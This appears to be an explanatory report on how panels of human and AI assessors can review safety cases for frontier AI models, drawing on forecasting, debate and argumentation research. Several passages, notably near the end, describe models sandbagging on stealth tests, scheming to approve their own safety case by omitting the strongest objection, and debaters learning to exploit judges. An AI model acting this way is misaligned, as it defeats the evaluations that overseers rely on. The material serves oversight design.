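Feedback works better when it includes reasons. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), some people saw the group's averages, some saw other people's reasons without the averages, and some estimated again with no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth, and their accuracy improved most. Those who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate. Presumably reasons helped more because people could check them, whereas they could learn from an average only that their estimate was unusual.

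For a joint review, this suggests circulating the assessors' written reasons before anyone reveals how many accepted the case. Assessors can check a reason, such as a claim that the tests covered only short tasks, but hearing that four out of five colleagues accepted the case mainly makes dissent uncomfortable. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, because people who give the same answer may have different grounds for it. The classical version of Delphi would miss these differences because it asks for reasons only from those with extreme answers.

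Delphi, IDEA and the nominal group technique all end with individual estimates instead of a public show of hands. Few of the experiments isolate the effect of this step, so the case for it is more indirect and rests mainly on the FDA's experience after it stopped its advisers from voting in turn. But a private final judgment takes almost no effort, and it lets an assessor who fell silent during the discussion say that the others have not persuaded them.

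## How can assessors be set to argue against a safety case and against each other?

Delphi and IDEA use whatever disagreement the experts already have. If five assessors all start out inclined to accept a safety case, they may not look hard for reasons to reject it. An organiser can create opposition by assigning some assessors to attack the case, whatever they privately think of it, or by having assessors who already disagree design a test together that might show which of them is wrong. Attacks are good at finding possible faults, and agreed tests help to decide whether a fault is real.

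### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, applies this idea to safety arguments, an approach known as eliminative argumentation. Under this approach, a passed test raises confidence only if it removes a specific reason for doubt.

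Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device's keypad. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They list six doubts. The experts might have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs might be inaccurate, there might have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions might have been unusual. The evidence removes the first four doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. This is not a 67% probability that the claim is true. They care mainly about the two remaining doubts, because someone can then decide whether those doubts deserve more work.

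The figure also depends on how hard the assessor looked for doubts. An assessor who thinks of only three and removes them all reaches 3|3, which looks like total confidence, while one who finds twenty and removes eighteen reaches only 18|20 but probably has better reason to trust the system.

BlackBerry QNX used the method for the 2018 safety certification of its operating system, and says it "certainly appears" to make a safety argument more honest. But the company is judging its own work, and its earlier cases, which used other methods, also satisfied the auditors.

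### How a doubt works in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, starts from a positive argument that the system is safe and then searches for defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain what happens to each one:

1. Someone attaches a doubt to a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step. It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
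2. The affected claim immediately counts as unsupported. So does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim.
3. Someone investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a defeater with a small argument of its own.
4. If that argument holds, the authors must change the case, and perhaps the system. They may instead accept the flaw as a residual risk, but only if they can justify calling it small.
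5. If the argument fails, the original claim recovers. The defeater stays on file for later readers who have the same worry.

An unsupported claim may still be true. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with very few human testers, which is a reason to doubt that the model is worse than humans at stealth. The model may well be worse, and the defeater shows only that this comparison has not established it.

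Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a counter-case. Outsiders may think of objections that would not occur to the authors, but a team that works entirely independently may attack an argument that nobody made. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the team start from the original case. The team looks for defeaters to each claim, and treats each defeater that the authors say they have dealt with as a possible claim in the counter-case.

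The six outside reviewers of the DeepMind case tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. Besides their counter-case about human oversight, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two others. In one, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks dangerous abilities, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. In the other, they argue that testing the finished model is not enough without evidence about how the company develops and manages it.

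The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two were accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software error sent millions of orders into the market within 45 minutes.

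CrowdStrike is a serious counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was well short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind might also reply that its own controls would catch such a change, or that a company would learn from one accident and prevent a second. The reviewers completed only one round of criticism, so nobody had to make these replies or answer them.

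### Putting the model on trial

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more balanced contest. The developer submits its safety case, and a group of outside experts submits a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Ideally, the two sides would exchange several rounds of arguments and deliberate in person. The proposal responds to Leveson's worry that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. Haddon-Cave went further after the Nimrod inquiry and wanted risk cases to replace safety cases.

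Clymer and colleagues leave the decision between the two sides to separate evaluators, who could be a regulator or an industry committee. They point to the FDA's advisory committees as a model, partly because these often let the public take part. A committee for AI could copy the FDA committees' current practice of having members vote simultaneously. In a joint review, the assessors who had written neither document could give verdicts on both, and the board or regulator would then decide.

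Clymer and colleagues describe this as putting AI systems "on trial", and Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer and its challengers to the prosecution. The comparison is misleading about the burden of proof. A criminal defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case, but in a safety case the burden lies with the developer, so if the evaluators cannot tell which side is right, they should not approve the system.

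A trial also works badly if one side has far more resources. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund organisations to prepare the risk case. Funding would not give these organisations equal access to information, though. The developer knows which experiments it ran and which it decided not to run. Without access to records of those decisions, outsiders may produce a risk case that consists mostly of possibilities they could not rule out.

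### Do people argue well for a view they were told to hold?

Management researchers have tested assigned opposition since the 1970s. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises a plan without proposing an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup makes a recommendation, a second makes a rival one based on opposite assumptions, and the two debate until they agree. Devil's advocacy is much like a search for defeaters, while dialectical inquiry is closer to writing a full counter-case.

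*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus discussion in a laboratory study. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out good assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their decisions. Assessors may therefore be more satisfied with a less thorough review.

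*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of such experiments. It found that devil's advocacy worked better than giving people only an expert's recommendation, which is roughly what a board has when it reads only the safety case. Dialectical inquiry showed no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation. This is a reason to start with a search for defeaters and to write full counter-cases only for the branches that matter most. Both sets of results come mainly from business problems, where "better" usually means that judges rated an answer higher.

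A more basic weakness of role-play is that it seems to work less well than sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, and found that sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of further arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people easily dismiss an objection when they know that the speaker may not believe it.

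A joint review can apply this finding easily because its assessors record separate verdicts first. The facilitator can then ask someone who actually rejected the case to write the counter-case. If everyone accepted it, the facilitator could ask the assessor with the most doubts, or bring in a known critic of the method. The fallback is a role-played attack, which is probably still better than none.

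### Rivals who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say in advance what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term and presented the method as an alternative to the usual practice, in which each side runs its own experiments and publishes criticism of the other's.

In an early example, from before the term was common, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Erez had found that participation helped, and Latham had found that it made little difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed experiments together and published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how they had assigned goals to the people who did not participate. Erez's experimenters had given them curt instructions, while Latham's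 had explained the reasons for the goal. Neither researcher could have found a mistake by rereading the other's published results.

For a safety case, take the two assessors who disagree about how often a stealthy model would fail a concealment task. One says 10% and the other 60%. They could ask the developer to train a copy of the model until it is good at concealment in other settings, and then run the copy on the task 50 times. The first assessor expects about 5 failures and the second about 30. Before the run, both sign a statement:

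- With fewer than 10 failures, they will treat the original result as strong evidence that the model lacks stealth.
- With more than 25, they will disregard the original result.
- With anything in between, they will ask for a better task.

The second assessor might reasonably object that a specially trained copy does not behave like a model that has become stealthy on its own. The assessor should raise this objection before the run. If it comes only after the assessor has seen 4 failures, the others cannot tell whether it is a real concern or an excuse.

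### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium compared two theories of consciousness in one of the largest adversarial collaborations to date, published in *Nature* in 2025. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a highly integrated network, which its supporters locate mainly towards the back of the brain.

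Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to design the experiments. Before collecting data, the researchers registered the predictions and how they would interpret the results. They then showed images to 256 participants for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three techniques.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image is visible | Present in some areas |
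| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised with one another during that time | Absent |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Present for some features of the image and weak or absent for others |
| Global workspace | A burst of activity follows when the image disappears | Mostly absent |

Each theory passed some tests and failed others, and the consortium concluded that the results challenged key parts of both. The leading theorists kept their views. Supporters of the workspace theory can say that participants may have stopped paying attention before the image disappeared, and supporters of integrated information theory can say that the electrodes covered too little of the back of the brain.

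After the consortium presented early results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiments had tested predictions made by particular theorists, which did not follow from the theory's core ideas. Both sides had agreed on the predictions in advance, but they had not persuaded all other researchers that these were the right ones to test.

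Safety assessors could face the same problem. A developer whose model did unexpectedly well on a stealth test might call the test peripheral. But a safety case states which claims depend on which evidence more explicitly than theories of consciousness usually do. Before the test, the assessors can ask the developer to mark the claims that would become unsupported if the model did better than expected, and the test isn't worth running if there are none.

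### Why two months of argument hardly moved anyone

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration on AI risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of the 22 participants were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. They spent about eight weeks in 2023 reading, discussing and looking for cruxes.

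The concerned group's median forecast fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points between the groups by only about one point.

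Finding a good crux may not bring people closer together. Suppose both groups agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each group should multiply its odds by ten. The sceptics go from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group goes from 20% to about 71%. Both have updated correctly, but they are now about 70 percentage points apart instead of 20. To reach the concerned group's original 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as otherwise.

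Assessors of a safety case will usually start closer together than the participants in the institute's study. Suppose one assessor thinks it 30% likely that a model lacks stealth and another thinks it 70% likely. They agree on a test that a model without stealth would fail 95% of the time and a stealthy model would fail only 5% of the time. If the model fails, they should move to 89% and 98%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 9. They can also see the result within days instead of waiting until 2030. The institute's study is therefore a poor guide to narrow technical disputes, but it may be a good guide to disputes about whether a developer should be building such a model at all.

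The study still helped locate the disagreement. Asked about the next thousand years, the groups gave median forecasts of 40% and 30% that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, which could include extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing and which outcomes to count. They also differed on broad questions, such as how quickly the world tends to change and who should bear the burden of proof. The institute scored each question by how much its answer was likely to change people's forecasts. A facilitator could use a similar score to decide which disputes to examine first.

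### Entrenched opponents and endless objections

A board that reads two well-argued positions and the result of an agreed test can make a better decision than one that reads a single report, even if neither side changes its mind. Arguing against each other may make assessors more stubborn. This concern has some support, since neither the consciousness researchers nor the forecasters changed their views much. Stubbornness does more damage if the opponents also give the deciding verdicts, which is a reason to have other people judge between them, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

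Endless objections are a harder problem. The rules of Assurance 2.0 seem at first to allow them, because if any open doubt leaves the top-level claim unsupported, a determined critic could block every model by adding one more. A developer could also bury a serious objection under replies. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against chains of denials and counter-denials from which nobody learns anything. They recommend that a reply usually dispute a specific step in the argument for the objection. For example, if a critic says the model failed on purpose because it recognised the test, the developer should give evidence about whether it recognised the test, rather than repeat that the failure was genuine.

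The burden of proof helps decide what happens when the arguments run out, but not when to stop arguing. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* describes a version of eliminative argumentation in which an author can end a line of doubt by marking an inference "Is OK" if its premise and conclusion are logically equivalent, because no gap then remains to attack. Hardly any inference about a frontier model is that secure. For the rest, Goodenough and colleagues would stop when no further doubt is credible. They admit that people can always think of more doubts, but say their method at least records the decision to stop so that others can review it.

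Developers and critics will disagree about what is credible, because developers want to stop early and critics want to continue. A fairer rule would require critics to say what finding would make them withdraw an objection. If they can name one and testing for it is affordable, the assessors would run the test. Once settled, an objection would stay closed unless something relevant changed. Later reviewers could use the written record that *Defeater Cards* proposes to decide when to reopen it.

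Some good objections would fail a strict version of this rule. For instance, there may be no reliable way to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose, but a critic should not have to drop the point. The assessors could stop discussing it and record it as a residual doubt, which the decision-maker must either accept in writing or treat as grounds for refusing approval. This would prevent the critic from holding up the review indefinitely and the developer from winning approval by waiting for the assessors to tire.

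## What can AI assessors add to a review panel?

Expert assessors are scarce and get tired. An AI system can read a safety case in minutes and challenge it again every time it changes. Researchers have tried language models, the systems behind chatbots, in three jobs that a panel needs done: finding defeaters, estimating how likely a claim is to be true, and arguing about a claim in front of a judge. The evidence is strongest for finding defeaters. None of the experiments below took place inside a real review of a frontier model, so applying their results to such a review is partly guesswork.

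### Finding defeaters

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, studied 171 defeaters that a language model generated for two industrial safety cases, one for an adaptive cruise control system and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

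That makes about 43 useful defeaters and 128 to dismiss. If it takes ten minutes to judge each one, the whole list takes more than 28 hours, or about 40 minutes per useful defeater. That is well worth the time if one of the 43 is a serious fault that nobody had noticed, but a waste if the case's authors had already thought of them all. The 25% figure doesn't show which is true. It may also be too high, because five of the seven researchers behind the defeater study also co-wrote *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), which describes the CERN case, so some of the people who confirmed the defeaters may have been judging their own tool.

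The defeaters vary in quality. One of the better ones was that the CERN case relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses, and assumes the system will always warn in time. A weaker one was that the inner workings of the cruise control were unclear, with no indication of which claim this undermined.

Two expert reviewers scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where it lies, and why it matters. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far the reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

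(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the cruise control case, the reviewers gave 42 of 75 defeaters (56%) the same score on why a flaw mattered. But each reviewer gave most defeaters the top score, so they would have matched about 57% of the time by chance, and kappa is −0.02. For the other parts and the CERN case, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.44.

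These scores measure how well a defeater is expressed, so the reviewers might still have agreed about which ones deserved investigation. Even so, a panel would be unwise to let one person reject generated defeaters alone. Rohlinger and colleagues instead propose training a classifier on the scores on which the two reviewers agreed, then using it to rate other defeaters. This would make the ratings more consistent, though they could still be wrong.

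In a talk with the same title as the 2024 study, Viger (2025) described a trial in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of the defeaters it generated to their cases, and found it especially useful for checking their work after a first pass. Only about 5% of the generated defeaters contained made-up or irrelevant content that nobody could repair.

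In the same trial, about 23% of defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, the remaining 47% came from both, and a method that ecologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many neither found. Of every 100 known defeaters, the model found 77, and people found 47 of those, or 61%. If people also found 61% of all the defeaters that exist, their 70 finds imply a total of about 115, so both searches missed about 15 for every 100 found. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes the searches are independent, and a model that learned from human writing is likely to overlook some of the same things as people.

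### Does a list of doubts make people more careful?

Viger argues that this use of AI is fairly safe, because a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence. That is true of each defeater on its own. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aviation systems at NASA, point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. People who use the tool may also be tempted to cut their own thinking short. An assessor who assumes that the model has caught the obvious faults may stop looking for them, and the list of defeaters as a whole then creates false confidence.

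Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments and concluded that the studies had not shown that the tools work. Several studies tested whether a model could reproduce defeaters that people had already published, which may have been in its training data. Most of the examples were also much smaller than a real safety case. Graydon and Lehman add that if models mostly repeat common patterns of doubt, they should perhaps be compared with a printed checklist of those patterns, which might help people just as much. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls the approach promising but notes that its coverage is limited and that it depends on human judgment.

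The models in these studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would probably write fewer vague objections. But better models would not settle the question about human attention and might make people less attentive, since they have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

### Can a model grade a whole case?

A model that could judge the quality of a safety case would save more time. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested this with four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on four published cases. The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria, including whether the argument was well formed and whether its claims were convincing when taken together.

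The models' agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with kappas between −0.16 and 0.15, most of them negative. The study's version of kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, which exaggerates the disagreement when most ratings are 2s and 3s. Each model's average ratings fell between 2.5 and 3.75, so the models seem to agree that the cases were middling, but a board that received these ratings would learn very little about which case to worry about.

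The written comments were more useful than the grades. In the case for a pump that delivers painkillers to patients, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence below it, and suggested types of test results that would support it. However, all four models sometimes made things up, such as references to parts of the argument that did not exist. They also failed to list every duplicated label when told to, a task a simple script could do reliably. One of the study's co-authors judged the quality of all the comments, so someone else should repeat that assessment.

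### Fifty experts made from one model

Barrett and colleagues used a language model to estimate probabilities, in a version of Delphi without any people. All of the experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. The researchers created 50 experts and gave each one of 40 roles, such as a futurist or a macroeconomist.
2. Each expert read a question and gave a probability.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, every expert saw the group's statistics and the individual answers, then tried again, for up to five rounds.
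4. The final figure was a weighted average, in which experts whose answers varied least between rounds counted most.

The weighting is questionable because it gives less weight to experts who change their minds, even though the point of showing them one another's answers is to let them do so. An expert who moves from 30% to 60% after reading a good argument counts for less than one who ignores it.

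Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that people had posted after the model's training data ended, and whose answers were now known. The model's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the site's users, even though the users could draw on months of news that the model didn't have for their last forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

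But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, even though their forecasts didn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The model's forecasts were less extreme than the users', so some of its advantage may have come from caution.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight defeaters from a published template for a safety case on cyber misuse. It assigned probabilities between 62% and 73% to seven of them, including that developers have little incentive to shut a system down and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It assigned 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around their safety training. The estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs.

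This shows that the method is repeatable, so a third party could check that a developer had not simply picked a convenient number. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, though, and nobody knows the correct probabilities for these defeaters. The 19% figure also came from a model whose training data ended in October 2023, before the outside reviews of scheming and sabotage described earlier. And seven of the eight estimates are so close together that they give an assessor little help in choosing which of those seven to investigate first.

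The amount of disagreement on such a panel depends largely on the model's settings. Barrett and colleagues chose a high "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random. They found that the experts' answers were too similar at a temperature of zero and useless at 2. Agreement among 50 copies therefore cannot count as 50 opinions. Disagreement may be more informative, because wrong forecasts in the Metaculus test tended to come from panels with more spread, although this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the result holds up, a facilitator could refer claims with a wide spread to human experts. Barrett and colleagues also suggest combining the model's forecasts with people's.

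### Why a debate might help a weaker judge

The third job is arguing before a judge. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person or weaker model decides between them. The hope is that the debaters will narrow a big question down to a small one, so that the judge can reach the right answer even if they couldn't work it out alone.

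Suppose a developer claims that a model failed 50 concealment tasks because it lacks stealth. One debater defends the claim. The other replies that the test software cut off the model's answer in task 31, and the defender says the answer was complete. The judge can settle this point by opening one log file, without understanding the other 49 tasks. If the answer stops in the middle of a word, the defender loses the point.

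This relies on the critic being able to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where it can't. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose naturally in earlier experiments, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that the honest debater knows there is a mistake but has no practical way to find it. Safety cases seem vulnerable to this. An analysis of training data might have 50 difficult steps, one of them wrong, and a critic who was sure the conclusion was false but couldn't find the bad step would lose if the rules required naming it.

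Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the flaw:

1. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

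If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the 50-step example, if neither AI knows which step is wrong, the estimator can give each step a 98% chance of being true, which is exactly right given what they both know. The prover can't show that 98% is too low for any particular step, so the obfuscation stops working.

An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion would hold under small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The protocol rejects a correct argument if every efficient way of breaking it down is unstable.

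This might seriously restrict safety cases. In the seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined, lowering confidence in each part from 99.3% to 97% would cut overall confidence from 95% to 81%. When a long chain of claims must all be true, small drops in confidence in each claim can greatly lower confidence in the whole, so a developer might have to add independent lines of argument before the safety case could pass the protocol. That is reasonable to ask of a developer, who bears the burden of proof, but it could also lead to the rejection of some safe systems.

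The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and no experiment has confirmed it for real safety cases. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability.

### What the debate experiments found

Most early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in the experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In several of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from the debaters finding the relevant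 passage.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Reducing wrong approvals is the more valuable improvement for a safety review, because approving a bad case is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a good one.

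In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference and was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often once it had a critic's speech to read, and summarised the criticism when it should have tested it. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, and programming problems have answers that a computer can check, unlike most claims in a safety case. But human assessors could easily do the same with a fluent AI critic.

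Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals and found no measurable change. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. If this applies to safety cases, a panel could ask for one independent written critique of an important claim instead of running a long AI debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, which included human judges. The researchers recruited the judges online and tested them on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question, with three short turns each. Judges who heard the debate went from 41% correct to 58%, while those who heard from a single consultant went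 from 51% to 49%.

This result is encouraging for debate, but 58% is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. The participants were members of the public, and they read arguments of at most 100 words per turn. Safety assessors would have expertise, documents and much more time.

AI judges did not benefit from debate as reliably. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A panel therefore can't assume that a debate will help the model it has chosen as judge.

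Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that this training makes models less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scores them, but they also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. An assessor who relies on an AI debate would want to know whether training had rewarded the debaters for being right or for being convincing.

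### Discussion or a vote?

Several AI systems can also act as a panel of judges, either discussing the question or voting on it. Carro and colleagues compared the two. For people, discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% after reading the debate and 62% after talking it over with others for three to ten minutes. Combining votes improved the accuracy of group decisions from 43% to 63% with a simple majority, and from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more.

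For AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel:

| Panel | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, required to reach consensus | 49% | 44% |
| Seven copies of one model, no consensus required | 51% | 48% |
| Seven judges drawn from five different models, no consensus required | 58% | 64% |

The fall from 49% to 44% and the rise from 58% to 64% were statistically significant, but the change in the middle row was not. Voting did slightly better than discussion when the judges were copies of one model, though its improvement over their initial answers was not statistically significant. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no clear difference under any method.

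The copies tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 17% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer 9% of the time. On the mixed panels, judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer more often (28%) than judges in a correct minority gave up theirs (11%).

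The scores start near 50% because the researchers instructed each AI judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, with nearly equal numbers of each. A judge told to hold a false belief may keep it because of that instruction. The mixed panels also had different personas and included stronger models, so variety may not explain all of their advantage. Still, the results don't support having copies of one model talk until they agree, and they suggest that a panel's make-up matters more than its size.

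### Panels from one developer, and the model under review

Two models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they are likely to share blind spots. If one accepts a badly designed concealment task because such tasks were common in its training, the other may accept it for the same reason. When errors are correlated in this way, adding more of the developer's models makes the panel look more certain without making it much more reliable.

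The near-zero kappas in *LLMs as Judges* show that models from different developers gave different grades, which does not establish that the models are independent. Nobody knew the correct grades, so the study could not measure how often the models were wrong in the same way. Two assessors can constantly disagree about whether a case deserves a 2 or a 3 and still both miss a fault that should have led to its rejection.

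AI assessors may also favour their own work. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which strong language models matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time but showed "self-enhancement bias", a tendency to favour their own answers. The models also tended to favour longer answers, and the order in which answers appeared affected their judgements. A model that helped write a developer's safety case is a poor choice to assess it, for much the same reason that a human author would be.

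The model under review should not give a verdict on its own safety case. If it is scheming, it has a motive to approve the case, and it could do so subtly by raising ten weak defeaters and leaving out the strong one. DeepMind worried that Gemini might underperform on purpose in tests of stealth, and the same worry applies when a model searches for faults in its own case. Even a model that is not scheming may favour its own work. The model can still be a source of information. Assessors could ask it how someone might get around its safeguards and check any promising ideas, without treating its silence about other problems as evidence of safety.

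Using AI assessors from several developers would reduce these problems, but the developer under review would have to let rivals' models read its confidential evidence. It could instead run openly available models on its own computers, although these may be worse at finding flaws.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using AI systems to search for defeaters and write critiques, as long as people check the results. This is best done after the human assessors have recorded their own defeaters and first verdicts, because they cannot then leave the first search to the model, and because the practitioners in Viger's trial found the tool useful at that stage. Several models from different developers could work separately, with the facilitator merging duplicates. Each surviving defeater should be labelled with the model that produced it, and dismissing one should take two people, given how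 poorly the reviewers of the 171 agreed.

AI systems might also look for conflicting assumptions in distant parts of a long case. This task suits a system that can read the whole case quickly, but none of these experiments tested it on a frontier safety case.

People should decide whether a defeater is real, how likely a disputed claim is, and whether the case holds. An AI system's probability estimate can go on the disagreement list as one more opinion, with its reasons, but its verdict should not count as a vote. Only someone who can answer for the consequences may accept a residual doubt.

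Before relying on an AI critic, a panel could run a test based on an audit that Elasky and colleagues propose to find out whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says. The facilitator could plant 20 faults in an old safety case and give it to the AI critic and a group of human assessors who don't know where the faults are. If the critic finds no faults that the assessors missed, it isn't worth the time it takes to read. If it finds 15 and the assessors dismiss 10 of them without opening the evidence, a better model won't help, and the panel needs to change how its people handle criticism.

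## How would a joint review run from start to finish?

The procedure in this section is a synthesis. Nobody has carried it out on a frontier model, and no source proposes it as a whole. Courts, expert panels and earlier AI reviews have used most of the steps separately:

| Step | Where it comes from | Closest use on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision and the claim | Safety engineering | Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims for their pilot |
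| 2. Give all assessors the same evidence | SSHAC earthquake studies | The six reviewers of the DeepMind case shared public documents |
| 3. Collect separate written verdicts | FDA committees, IDEA | The six reviewers wrote down their first doubts separately |
| 4. Compile the disagreement list | Joint statements in court | METR lists its disagreements with developers, but not with other assessors |
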